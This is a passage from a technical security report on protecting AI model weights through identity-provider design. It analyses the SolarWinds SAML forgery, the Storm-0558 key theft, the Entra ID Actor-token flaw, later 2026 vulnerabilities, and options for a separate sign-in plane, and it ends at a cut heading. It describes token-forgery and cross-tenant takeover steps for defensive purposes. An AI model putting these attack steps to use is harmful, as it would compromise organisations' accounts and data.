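An identity provider keeps the private half of a signing key, uses it to sign tokens, and shares the public half with every service that has to check them. AWS, for example, receives the public half in the metadata document. A service can use it to confirm that someone who held the private half signed the token and that nobody has changed the token since, but not who signed it or whether the person named in it ever signed in. *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, warned that attackers were abusing the trust between providers and cloud services to reach protected data.

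A service also has to check more than the signature. The key must be one that may sign for this kind of account, and the token must come from the right tenant, be meant for this service, and not have expired. An attacker who has stolen the right key can pass all of these checks, because they can fill in every field of the token themselves. If a service skips one of the checks, an attacker might be able to get into someone else's tenant with a genuine token from their own, without stealing a key.

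Multifactor authentication doesn't help in either case, because a forger skips the sign-in.

### SolarWinds: stealing the customer's own key

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the agency behind Midnight Blizzard, forged SAML assertions with keys stolen from its victims. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* dates the campaign to at least March of that year. Many victims used Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The intruders had added malicious code to Orion before SolarWinds signed it with its own certificate, so the signature on the program was as genuine as it was misleading. The attack on the victims' cloud services then went like this:

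1. Orion usually had broad privileges in a customer's network. The intruders used this foothold to become administrators of the customer's Active Directory.
2. They took the private key that the customer's own sign-in server used for SAML. This was typically a server running Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft software that lets a company act as its own identity provider.
3. They wrote assertions in the names of real users and signed them with the key. Microsoft says that they could impersonate any existing account this way.
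4. They presented the assertions to Microsoft's cloud services, which accepted them without asking the customer's server whether it had issued them.
5. They added credentials to applications that already existed in the victim's tenant, so that they could return without forging anything.

CISA calls the results of step 3 "unauthorized but valid tokens".

A customer could hardly have spotted the malicious code in Orion, but it could have done more to protect the key, which was on a server it ran. Attackers could also reach such a server without Orion. CISA found that some intrusions began with guessed passwords or poorly secured administrator credentials. Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes a warning that attackers had used a flaw in VMware's identity products to do the same thing, and that many other groups might be using the technique.

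A hardware security module, which signs without releasing the key, would stop an intruder from copying the key. However, an intruder who controls the server might still get the device to sign a false assertion. The intruder could also make the cloud trust another server, which Microsoft saw in this campaign. The simplest prevention is to sign people in directly with Okta or Entra ID, which leaves the signing key with the vendor. If a company still uses AD FS for anyone who can reach the weights, every administrator of that server belongs on its map of people who can produce a login.

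### Spotting an assertion that the provider never issued

When an attacker uses a forged token, the cloud service logs a login that the identity provider has no record of handling. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* recommends looking for logins to cloud services that have no matching events on the AD FS server and the domain controllers. It also recommends looking for exports of the signing certificate and changes to the list of trusted servers.

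The forged assertions can look odd as well. CISA's alerts list several signs:

- The assertion is valid for much longer than usual, such as 24 hours instead of one.
- Its time of issue and time of use are identical, whereas a real user normally takes a few seconds.
- The details of multifactor authentication are missing or unusual.
- It lacks a custom field that the company has told its provider to add to every assertion.

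A careful forger can avoid all four after studying a genuine assertion, so matching the two sets of logs is more dependable, but it requires logs from the time of the attack. Microsoft then kept audit records for 90 days under its standard government and business licences. CISA issued its emergency directive on December 13, about nine months after the campaign began, so many victims would have lost the records of the first months.

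A company that finds even one forged assertion has a lot of work to do. CISA warns that fixing individual accounts or servers will probably not remove the intruders, and tells victims to consider their entire identity trust store compromised. As part of the repair, the company has to replace the signing key and remove the old certificate from every service that trusts it. Until then, the thief can keep using the old key to forge assertions that those services will accept.

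### Storm-0558: a stolen Microsoft key

In the second major case, Microsoft lost one of its own keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account. The Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. The Board links the group to China. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

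The attack relied on two mistakes at Microsoft. The first was failing to retire an old key. Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and meant to retire it in March 2021. But its staff replaced these keys by hand, and they stopped after a replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, so this one still worked in 2023.

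The second mistake was in how Microsoft checked tokens. Customers had asked for one web address that listed the current keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided it, but did not properly update the software that read the list, so the software did not tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted tokens for business mailboxes even when they were signed with a consumer key. Together, the two mistakes gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

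Microsoft does not know how the group got the key, though it drew up 46 hypotheses. In a September 2023 post, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 12, 2024. The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the key theft but has no direct evidence. Customers therefore can't be sure that Microsoft has closed the route the group used, and the Board considered it unresolved whether the group took other keys.

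### How the State Department noticed

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a more expensive licence that included the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes. Its security team used the log to work out which applications normally opened its mailboxes, and wrote a rule to flag access by anything else. The rule raised an alert on June 16, 2023. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day.

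Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen credentials or compromised devices, and did not find until June 26 that somebody was forging tokens. Meanwhile, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft had initially suggested that the attackers were stealing tokens from those devices. Anyone investigating a login that looks impossible should consider early that the fault may lie with the provider, as BeyondTrust did with Okta.

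The Commerce Department had not bought the extra logs. Microsoft told it of the intrusion on June 23 and turned the logging on, but the logs recorded only what happened afterwards. Later records from Microsoft showed that the group had been reading Commerce's email since at least June 6. The Board recommends that cloud providers give customers such logs for free and keep them for at least six months. It also points out that few organizations analyzed these logs in any detail, so having them would not have been enough.

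No customer could have prevented the forgery or stopped it alone. Microsoft had to invalidate the key, after which the group switched to phishing. Invalidating the key also helped the investigators, who could then treat any further use of it as hostile.

### What the Board wanted providers to change

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It compared Microsoft with its competitors and listed practices that at least one major provider already used. Several would have limited the damage from a stolen key:

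| Practice | Effect on a stolen key |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic replacement of keys, for example monthly | The key stops working soon after the theft |
| A separate key for each customer | The thief can forge tokens for only one customer |
| A database of every token issued | The provider can reject a token that isn't in it |
| Isolated key storage, such as hardware security modules | The key is harder to steal |

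Google adopted the database after an attack in 2009. But the Board notes that this method can't protect outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity service. An AWS account that accepts sign-ins from Entra ID lacks this protection because AWS can't look up a token in Microsoft's records. The customer has to compare the records itself, usually after the login.

In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) wrote as a member of the Board that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to fix its foundations. Customers can't easily verify this from outside. The Board proposed that CISA check every year which practices each major provider had adopted and publish the results, which would be better evidence than a provider's own assurances.

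### Actor tokens: a missing check on the tenant

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to become an administrator of almost any Entra tenant without stealing a key. He explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services use undocumented "Actor tokens" to communicate with each other on a user's behalf. To act for a user, Exchange requests an Actor token from a Microsoft service, places it inside a second token that names the user, and sends both to the target service.

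Microsoft signs the inner token, called an Actor token, but the outer token is unsigned. Anyone who holds an Actor token can therefore write any user's identifier in the outer token and act as that user for 24 hours. Nobody can revoke the Actor token during that time.

This was already risky within one tenant. Mollema got an Actor token in his own test tenant and changed the tenant ID in the outer token to that of another tenant. He expected an access-denied error. Instead, the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for managing Entra ID, returned an error saying that the user did not exist, which meant it had accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant. When he supplied the identifier of a real user there, the API returned that tenant's data.

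An attacker could have taken over a tenant as follows:

1. Look up the tenant's ID, which is public.
2. Find one user's internal identifier. These are incremental numbers, so guessing a valid one would have taken minutes to hours.
3. Act as that user and list the Global Administrators with their identifiers.
4. Act as a Global Administrator and change anything that person could change.

Guest accounts offered a faster route. When a company invites an outsider into its tenant, the guest's record there includes their identifier from their home tenant. An attacker could read these identifiers in one tenant, use them to enter the guests' home tenants, and repeat. Mollema estimated that someone could have collected, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. He tested the individual steps only on his own tenants.

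Conditional Access, the Entra feature that enforces sign-in policies, had no effect on these tokens, so requiring security keys and managed laptops for every user would not have blocked them. A separate Entra tenant for the weights would have been just as exposed. Since a Global Administrator can take control of Azure subscriptions, the attacker could have reached any weights stored in them.

### What the logs would have recorded

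Most of this attack would have left the victim nothing to find:

| Action | Record in the victim's tenant |
| --- | --- |
| Requesting an Actor token | None |
| Writing the outer token | None |
| Reading users, groups, policies and applications | None |
| Changing any of these | Usually an entry in the audit log |

The entry for a change would have shown the Global Administrator's username but the display name of a Microsoft service, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online". Mollema published a search for this combination. The search excludes group operations because some Microsoft products legitimately use Actor tokens for them. A company whose weight access depends on a group should therefore check changes to that group separately.

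Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, the day he found it. Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17. It also blocked the use of customers' credentials to obtain Actor tokens for the old interface on August 6. Microsoft assigned the flaw a public catalogue number, CVE-2025-55241, on September 4, and Mollema published his account on September 17. The flaw's severity score later rose from 9.0 to the maximum of 10, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft patch of widespread Entra ID authentication flaw disclosed*.

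Microsoft found no sign in its own records that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers can search for suspicious changes, but they have no records that would show whether anyone read their data.

### The August 2026 flaw and Microsoft's correction

On August 20, 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-69836, another flaw in Entra ID with a severity score of 10. It let an attacker with no account run code in the service over the network. The cause was unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data it receives without checking that the data is safe. A Microsoft engineer found the flaw, and the company fixed it before announcing it.

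The advisory originally marked the flaw as exploited. On August 21, Microsoft (2026) changed this to "No" and stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company did not immediately explain the change. Some articles still say the flaw was exploited, including Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Patches Entra ID RCE Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks*. Any claim that this flaw proves attackers have broken into Entra ID relies on a statement Microsoft has withdrawn.

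The advisory doesn't explain which part of Entra ID the code would have run in, or whether it could have reached signing keys or customers' directories. Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything, which is true of the repair, but it published no signs of an attack for them to look for.

Similar disclosures were frequent in 2026. In January, CIRCL's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in the database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, recorded a flaw with a severity score of 9.3. In September, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-62916* (2026) listed a flaw, scored at 9.1, that let someone without an account bypass authentication. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-83941* (2026) listed a missing permission check, scored at 9.9, that could be exploited from an account with few privileges. None of the three entries records exploitation.

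These numbers may reflect more disclosure rather than a decline in Entra ID's safety. Cloud providers used to fix many flaws without announcing them when customers had nothing to install, and the Cyber Safety Review Board urged them to announce these fixes too. Microsoft says it published the August flaw for transparency. Still, given this list, a company protecting model weights should probably expect more critical flaws in its provider and plan for one that an attacker finds first.

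### Connect Health: exploited, but limited

In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the interface to Entra Connect Health, a service for monitoring a company's own identity servers. Attackers found it before Microsoft did. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data*, Microsoft introduced the flaw on July 23, discovered it on November 9 and fixed it on November 19, so it was open for almost four months.

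The intruders could read the email addresses of a tenant's technical contacts and some details about the tenant, such as its name, licence and last directory synchronization time, but they could not change anything. Microsoft said that the flaw exposed no passwords, authentication tokens or valid keys. It has not disclosed how many tenants the intruders looked at. Cybernews' *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* lists much the same exposed data, though its headline could suggest something worse.

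The stolen details are most useful for phishing. A caller who knows an administrator's address and when the company's directory last synchronized can convincingly claim that a synchronization failed. Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant authentication for technical contacts who are also administrators. A company can also make its technical contact a shared mailbox that nobody uses to sign in, so that a similar leak would not identify an administrator.

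### Whether a forged token could open an AWS or Google account

None of these reports describes an attacker using a forged token or an Entra ID flaw to get into an AWS or Google Cloud account. The routes below are inferences from how the services work.

The SolarWinds technique would probably work on an AWS account that trusts a company's sign-in server directly. AWS relies on the token's signature, so a thief with the server's private signing key could forge a token for any role that trusts that server. With Identity Center in between, the thief would instead forge a token for an engineer who already has access. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists rented cloud infrastructure among the systems threatened by forged SAML tokens.

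AWS's SAML check should have rejected tokens signed with the key that Storm-0558 stole, because customers would not have uploaded that key. Google Cloud's OIDC option is harder to judge, because services that use OIDC can fetch the provider's current list of keys from a web address, and Microsoft's mistake involved software that misread such a list. The Board warned that outside applications relying on Microsoft's identity service could have accepted the forged tokens if they checked them badly, but it did not name AWS or Google.

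Actor tokens offered a more plausible route. Mollema writes that an attacker could have created a new administrator, then signed in to any outside application connected to the tenant. If AWS was one of these, the attacker could have added the new user to the group with access to the weights, waited for the change to reach Identity Center, and signed in. Because Entra ID would have issued a genuine assertion, comparing AWS's logins with Entra's would have found no mismatch. The only signs of the attack would have been the new user and the changed group.

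As for the August 2026 flaw, Microsoft has published too little to say whether it offered a route at all.

### What a customer can still do

The five cases differ in how much was up to the customer:

| Case | Could a customer prevent it? | Could a customer detect it? | What could limit the damage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds forgery | Partly, by protecting its signing key or not having one | Yes, by matching logins to the provider's records | Replacing the key and rebuilding trust |
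| Storm-0558 | No | Yes, with extra logs and a custom rule | Keeping credentials and recovery messages out of email |
| Actor tokens | No | Changes only | Weight accounts that demand more than an Entra login |
| CVE-2026-69836 | No | Unknown | The same, if an attacker had used it |
| Connect Health | No | Unclear | Phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators |

Most of the useful defenses against flaws inside the provider are in the accounts that hold the weights. A valid login should not be enough to copy the weights. On AWS, for example, the company can set a rule on the key that decrypts the weights so that it works only for requests from the company's private network. Somebody who forged an engineer's login from elsewhere would get the engineer's role but could not use it to decrypt the weights. Limits on how much data can leave the environment would slow down an intruder who got inside.

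These rules fail if the forger can sign in as someone who can change them, so the roles that can edit the rules need a login that doesn't depend on the same provider. Whether that login requires a second tenant or a second vendor depends on which of these failures the company wants to survive.

Detection is easier for weight accounts than for a whole company. If each of the eight approved engineers in the earlier example opens AWS three times a day, the company has 24 logins a day to compare with the provider's records. A script can do this every few minutes and raise an alert for any login without a match. The company still needs its alerts on new users, resets and group changes, because an attacker who controls the provider can produce logins that match. Both sets of logs should go to storage that the provider's administrators can't reach, and should be kept for more than 90 days, the retention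 period that left many SolarWinds victims without records.

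## Choosing how far to separate identity for model weights

A company must decide whether the few people approved to access its model weights should sign in through the same provider as everyone else. The measures described so far make a shared provider safer, but its super administrators can still grant anyone access, and a customer can do little about a forged token or a flaw on the vendor's side. A second identity plane avoids some of these dangers, but it adds another system that the company might run badly.

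### Five ways to arrange sign-in

The options, from least separation to most, are:

1. One provider with stricter rules for the weight roles. Everyone stays in the same Okta org or Entra tenant, and the company applies the protections described earlier: a hardware key at every sign-in to the weight accounts, no help-desk resets for the approved engineers, and roles assigned by name.
2. A second tenant at the same vendor. The company opens another Okta org or Entra tenant for the weights, with its own users, administrators and policies. Staff already know the product.
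3. A second vendor. A company that uses Entra ID for most purposes might use Okta for the weights, or the reverse. The weight accounts trust only the second vendor.
4. Accounts native to the cloud, with hardware keys. The engineers get logins in the cloud provider's own directory, such as the one built into AWS's Identity Center or Google's Cloud Identity. The weight accounts trust no outside provider.
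5. A self-run provider on an isolated network. The company runs its own identity software on a network with no link to the internet, and engineers sign in from computers attached to that network.

Options 2 to 5 help only if the new plane replaces the old one. If the weight accounts still accept logins from the shared provider, perhaps as a fallback, an intruder can attack whichever plane is weaker.

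On AWS, the weight accounts also have to move out of the shared organization. In the earlier example, a second Okta org would remove the five super administrators' access, but the four administrators of the AWS organization could still reach the weight accounts.

### How each option holds up against the five routes

The table shows whether each of the five kinds of attack from the previous sections would reach the weights. The entries are judgments based on how the services work, since nobody has published a test of all five options.

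| Option | Stolen session | Help-desk reset | Cross-tenant application | Forged token | Vendor flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One provider, stricter rules | Stops an engineer's copied cookie, but not an administrator's | Blocked if the help desk can reset neither engineers nor administrators | Open to any application that can change users or roles | Open | Open |
| Second tenant, same vendor | Corporate sessions don't work | Blocked | Blocked if the tenant admits no outside applications | Open if the thief has the vendor's key | Open |
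| Second vendor | Corporate sessions don't work | Blocked | Blocked if the tenant admits no outside applications | Open to the second vendor's key instead | Open to the second vendor's flaws instead |
| Cloud accounts with hardware keys | Corporate sessions don't work | Blocked | Blocked, except for roles given to suppliers | Blocked | Open to the cloud provider's flaws only |
| Self-run, isolated | Corporate sessions don't work | Blocked | Blocked | Open to a thief who gets the company's own key | Open to someone already on the network |

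A second tenant protects against most attacks on the company but not against flaws in the vendor's own systems, such as the one in Microsoft's Actor tokens.

A second identity vendor protects against vendor flaws less than it seems to. If the weight accounts trust only Okta, a flaw in Entra ID no longer affects them, but a flaw in Okta does, and the company can't know in advance which vendor will have the next serious one. Cloud-native accounts remove a trusted party, because the company already relies on AWS or Google to keep the weights safe. A serious flaw in either cloud could expose the weights it holds, however people sign in.

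None of the options protects the sessions that engineers open in the new plane. Malware on an engineer's laptop can copy a session cookie for the weight accounts as easily as one for the corporate wiki, so it matters which laptop engineers use under every option.

An isolated identity provider makes little sense for weights in an ordinary AWS account, because an engineer's browser has to reach AWS over the internet. It suits weights that are themselves on an isolated network. To protect weights from leading state hackers, RAND recommends physically separate storage, which it suspects isn't feasible with a standard cloud service but might be with a more tailored one.

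### Weights on Azure

A company that keeps weights on Azure can't avoid Entra ID, because every Azure subscription relies on an Entra tenant. Azure's native accounts are also Entra accounts. Even if engineers signed in through Okta or a self-run provider first, an attacker who forged Entra tokens or exploited a flaw in Entra ID could bypass that provider.

The strongest choice on Azure is therefore a second Entra tenant with no outside applications. The company could also keep the keys that decrypt the weights outside Azure, so that someone who took over the tenant would find only encrypted files in storage. A model in use would still be exposed, because the machines running it have to decrypt the weights, and someone with full control of the subscription controls those machines.

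Hardware may eventually close this gap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for AI chips that decrypt weights only inside the chip and can block access by the computer they are attached to. It notes that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips this protection still depends on the computer's main processor. For now, a company that cannot accept depending on Entra ID has to keep its weights somewhere else.

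### Working out the risk with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when a second identity plane is worth having. All the values below are invented because there is no public data on the yearly chance of losing weights through an identity provider.

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone steals the weights by a route that has nothing to do with the identity provider, such as a bribed engineer or a flaw in AWS. Let q be the yearly chance that someone compromises the shared provider and uses it to take the weights, and set it at 2%. The weights survive the year only if neither happens, so the total risk is:

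1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 2.5%

A second plane changes the calculation in two ways. It may inherit some of the first plane's risk, for example because both use the same vendor, and b is the share that it inherits. It can also fail in ways of its own, with a yearly chance r. The total becomes:

1 − 0.995 × (1 − bq) × (1 − r)

The value of b depends on the option. Suppose the 2% includes 0.4 percentage points for forged tokens and vendor flaws, and 0.1 for staff and laptops that both planes would share. A second tenant shares both risks, so b is (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Cloud-native accounts share only the risk from staff and laptops, so b is 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. With a second vendor, b is also 0.05, but that vendor's own flaws add 0.4 percentage points to r.

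| Arrangement | b | r | Yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared provider | – | – | 2.5% |
| Second tenant, run poorly | 0.25 | 3% | 4.0% |
| Second tenant, run adequately | 0.25 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Second tenant, run well | 0.25 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Second vendor, run well | 0.05 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Cloud-native accounts, run well | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

How well the company runs the second plane matters more here than which option it picks. A neglected second tenant is worse than no separation, because separation lowers the risk only if r is below q(1 − b) ÷ (1 − bq), which is about 1.5% when b is 0.25 and about 1.9% when b is 0.05.

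The formula multiplies the chances of survival, which assumes that the remaining failures are independent. They probably aren't, because a determined state attacker would try several routes at once, and a careless company is likely to be careless about more than one of them. For values this small, though, the assumption hardly affects the comparison. The total must lie between the largest of the separate risks and their sum. This puts the shared provider between 2.0% and 2.5%, the adequate second tenant between 1.0% and 2.0%, and the poor one between 3.0% and 4.0%, so their order stays the same.

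The values are much less certain. In particular, r would probably rise once attackers learned that the weights had their own plane, because those who want the weights would focus on it.

The 0.5% estimate for other routes may also be too low. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking model weights, including break-ins and bribery, and warns that spending more to defend against one kind doesn't make up for weak defenses against another. If the other routes add up to 5% instead, the total risk is 6.9% with the shared provider and 5.3% with well-run cloud accounts. Separation then removes less than a quarter of the risk, compared with about two-thirds in the original example. A company that lets hundreds of people copy the weights should restrict that access before it buys a second identity provider.

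### The case for keeping one provider

The best argument for sharing an identity provider is that with two, someone may forget to remove a departing engineer from both. In its guidance on user inventories, the NSA tells organizations to list every system that authenticates people and extract the user records from each one. Every additional system makes this harder. A missed account in the weight plane is also unusually dangerous, because it gives a former employee, possibly one who left angry, access to the company's most valuable asset.

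Monitoring may also suffer. The security team knows what normal activity looks like at the main provider and has spent years adjusting its alerts there, but it would have to start again with a system that few people use. RAND recommends single sign-on even at its lowest level of security, because fewer ways to sign in give attackers fewer places to try. It also warns that companies often neglect their less common login methods, citing attackers who got into the software company Citrix by guessing passwords through IMAP, an old email protocol.

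The two planes may also be less separate than they appear. A company has only a few people who understand identity systems, and the same person may well administer both from one laptop. An attacker who infects that laptop, or bribes or threatens the administrator, gets access to both planes.

Code can also connect the planes. Someone who controls the corporate provider may be able to change a program that later runs next to the weights, without signing in to the weight accounts. Programs also need identities. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for AI clouds, includes support for OIDC federation for workloads. If a training job gets its tokens from a corporate build system, the weights still depend on the corporate plane, even if every engineer has a separate login.

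Finally, people avoid inconvenient security. A researcher who finds the new sign-in too slow may put a supposedly temporary copy of the weights somewhere easier to reach. RAND lists forgotten and poorly protected copies among the ways an organization can lose its weights. In the calculation above, if the inconvenience doubled the risk from other routes, from 0.5% to 1%, the adequately run second tenant would have a total risk of 2.5%, the same as sharing.

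### Why these objections weaken for a small group

Most of these objections apply to companies that run a second directory for hundreds of people. A directory for eight engineers and three administrators is much easier to manage.

The company can make access expire in case it forgets to remove someone who leaves. To protect against insiders and crime syndicates, RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to the weights and that people renew their permissions periodically. If permissions last a week, an engineer who leaves but is never removed loses access within seven days. Another person has to approve each renewal, because automatic renewal would keep the forgotten account active.

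Monitoring could improve, since the weight plane has only about 24 logins a day to check. The same analysts can watch both planes, because the company can send them the logs without giving them any control over the second identity provider.

RAND's warning about neglected logins mostly concerns additional ways into the same system, so it applies more to a company that keeps the shared provider as a fallback than to one that replaces it. The replacement will still need an emergency login and a way to recover lost access, and either could easily be neglected. Experts told RAND that even well-defended companies may have a few people, for example in the legal department, with break-glass access to every encryption key.

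The company can solve the problem of shared laptops by buying 11 that staff use only for the weight environment and that the corporate help desk doesn't manage. These would cost almost nothing compared with a training run. For defense against state groups, RAND goes further and recommends machines with far fewer features than a normal computer, such as Chromebooks.

Shared staff are harder to deal with, and a small company may not have enough people to staff the two planes separately. It can require a second person's approval for important changes, but the same two people could still approve changes in both planes. Reviewing every program that touches the weights makes it harder to slip in malicious code from the corporate side, but doesn't rule it out. Some of b will therefore remain whatever the company does.

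The inconvenience is easier to justify if it affects few people. Many researchers only need to send text to a model and read its answers, which doesn't require access to the weights. But RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work do need full access, so restricting it will hinder some researchers. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how much to restrict access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, in the low tens for example, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

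The number of people who need direct access to the weights is disputed, and it largely determines whether separation is worthwhile. If a company can keep that number in the low tens, it can probably run a second identity plane well. If 200 researchers need direct access, the second plane will soon have its own help desk, forgotten accounts and much the same weaknesses as the first.

### What RAND recommends about sign-in

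RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of security for weights, each intended to stop a more capable kind of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These are the ones most relevant to identity:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for sign-in and access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on through a standard provider, with multifactor authentication |
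| 2 | Professional opportunists | Hardware keys, with a new check for anything done more than, for example, 60 seconds after the last one |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No more than 20 people who can copy the weights, approval of sensitive code by two people, and two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | No third-party access to the weights, a 24-hour delay on changes to the code that guards them, and four independent layers |
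| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, no recovery of lost keys, and eight independent layers |

The hardware-key rule at level 2 is already stricter than a prompt at each AWS sign-in. Under that rule, an engineer who worked for an hour would have to touch her key many times, and a thief who stole her cookie could use it for about a minute.

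None of the five lists includes a separate identity provider for weights, but some of RAND's other recommendations are difficult to follow without one. RAND counts a layer of security as independent only if people expect it to hold when every other layer has failed completely. If a company protects its weights with a private network, a cloud role and a key management system, and staff sign in to all three through Okta, those controls count as only one layer against someone who controls Okta.

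Approval by two people has the same weakness. If both approvers sign in through the shared provider, an intruder who controls it can sign in as both of them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows this kind of approval workflow, but also mentions cryptographic methods that split a secret between two people. These methods protect better against this attack, because an intruder who can impersonate both people still doesn't have their halves of the secret.

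RAND's limit of 20 people means little unless it covers everyone on the map. The example company would have met it easily by counting only its eight approved engineers, even when at least 37 people could produce a login.

Limits on how much data each person can extract also weaken when one intruder can log in as every user. RAND suggests, as an example, letting approved researchers extract 1 GB a month each from a protected server, with no more than 50 accounts receiving this allowance. One dishonest researcher would need decades to extract a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled the identity provider could use all 50 accounts and take 50 GB a month. RAND assumes that thieves can compress weights to four bits each. If the model stores them at 16 bits, the intruder would need to extract only 250 GB, which would take five months.

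Limiting the total data that can leave works much better. RAND gives the example of allowing out less than 1% of the weights' size per year across all users, which is less than 10 GB for the same model. At level 4, it recommends enforcing such limits in hardware, for instance with cables of limited capacity, so that nobody can change them by logging in.

### Plans for the highest level of security

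RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, is meant to enable AI developers to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The network it describes has no outside connections, which in practice rules out signing in through Okta or Entra ID over the internet. But the network may include several buildings and remote offices, so the company would still need a system inside the network to identify staff across them.

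The draft doesn't say how. Its section on identification and authentication has only one control, which requires AI chips to prove their identity to each other before they exchange data. But the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips, and leaves more ordinary ones to existing government standards and later versions. The fact that it omits staff sign-in therefore doesn't imply that the task force considers a shared provider acceptable.

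RAND interviewed eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, and the draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. These people don't necessarily support everything in the two documents. Their involvement suggests that the recommendations are worth taking seriously, but it isn't evidence that any laboratory follows them.

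A separate identity plane for weights also wouldn't cover a company's other secrets. A later RAND report looks at algorithmic insights, the discoveries that help a company build better models. Unlike weights, these are spread across code, documents and conversations, so a company can't isolate them on a few servers. They will mostly stay behind the corporate identity provider, so it will still need strong protection after the weights have moved.

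### Which option to choose

Every company with valuable weights should start with stricter rules at its existing provider. These are cheap, take effect quickly, and protect the code and documents that will stay there. A company that can't spare anyone to maintain a second plane may do best to go no further, given how badly the neglected second tenant did in the calculation.

A small group that works with weights on AWS or Google Cloud, and has someone to manage its sign-in, should probably use cloud-native user accounts with hardware security keys. On AWS, those users should be in Identity Center's built-in directory rather than created in each AWS account with long-lived access keys. The AWS accounts that hold the weights need their own AWS organization to have a separate Identity Center directory. On Azure, the most separation a company can get is a second Entra tenant.

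A second vendor makes more sense as an additional layer than as a replacement. If engineers need an Okta login to reach the private network and a separate cloud login to use the weights, an intruder has to defeat both. This is closer to what RAND means by independent layers, provided that neither login can be used to reset the other. However, a failure of either one locks the engineers out.

A self-run provider suits companies that expect a capable state to try to steal their weights and are prepared to move them onto an isolated network. Running one on the ordinary corporate network would expose a company to the same problem as the SolarWinds victims, who failed to protect their own signing keys. RAND advises organizations at its two lowest security levels to use existing identity products without modification, because their changes are more likely to add flaws than remove them. From level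 3 upward, it considers custom work worthwhile if the work builds on well-established software.

A company is likely to choose less separation than would be best for everyone else, because it pays for the second plane itself while much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on other people. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Anyone judging a developer's security from outside should therefore ask which attackers the developer has planned for, and whether it counted only its own losses when it decided that a shared provider was good enough.

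## Building a separate identity plane step by step

The example company has eight approved engineers and three administrators for its weights on AWS. To give them a separate identity plane, it needs a new AWS organization with its own directory, administrators, laptops and recovery procedures. It should register a new domain and buy the laptops before creating the organization, which requires an email address and a computer that corporate IT does not control.

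### 1. Create a separate organization

An administrator opens a new AWS account, makes it the management account of a new organization, and creates the weight accounts under it.

The company could instead move its existing weight accounts over, but their old permissions would move too. For example, OrganizationAccountAccessRole stays in an account that changes organizations, so users in the old management account could keep full administrative access until someone deletes the role. Copying the weights into new accounts and encrypting them with new keys is cleaner, but the company then has to find and delete the old copies, including backups.

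AWS's *Multiple organizations* advises most customers to have only one production organization and one for testing, because central policies apply only within an organization. The example company will have to copy its service control policies into the new organization and maintain both copies, which is manageable for three weight accounts.

Finance staff don't need a login to the new management account to pay its bills. In November 2025, AWS launched Billing Transfer (AWS, 2025), which lets one organization's management account pay another organization's bills while that organization keeps control of its own security. The corporate organization can see what the weight accounts spend but gets no access to them.

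### 2. Choose the identity source

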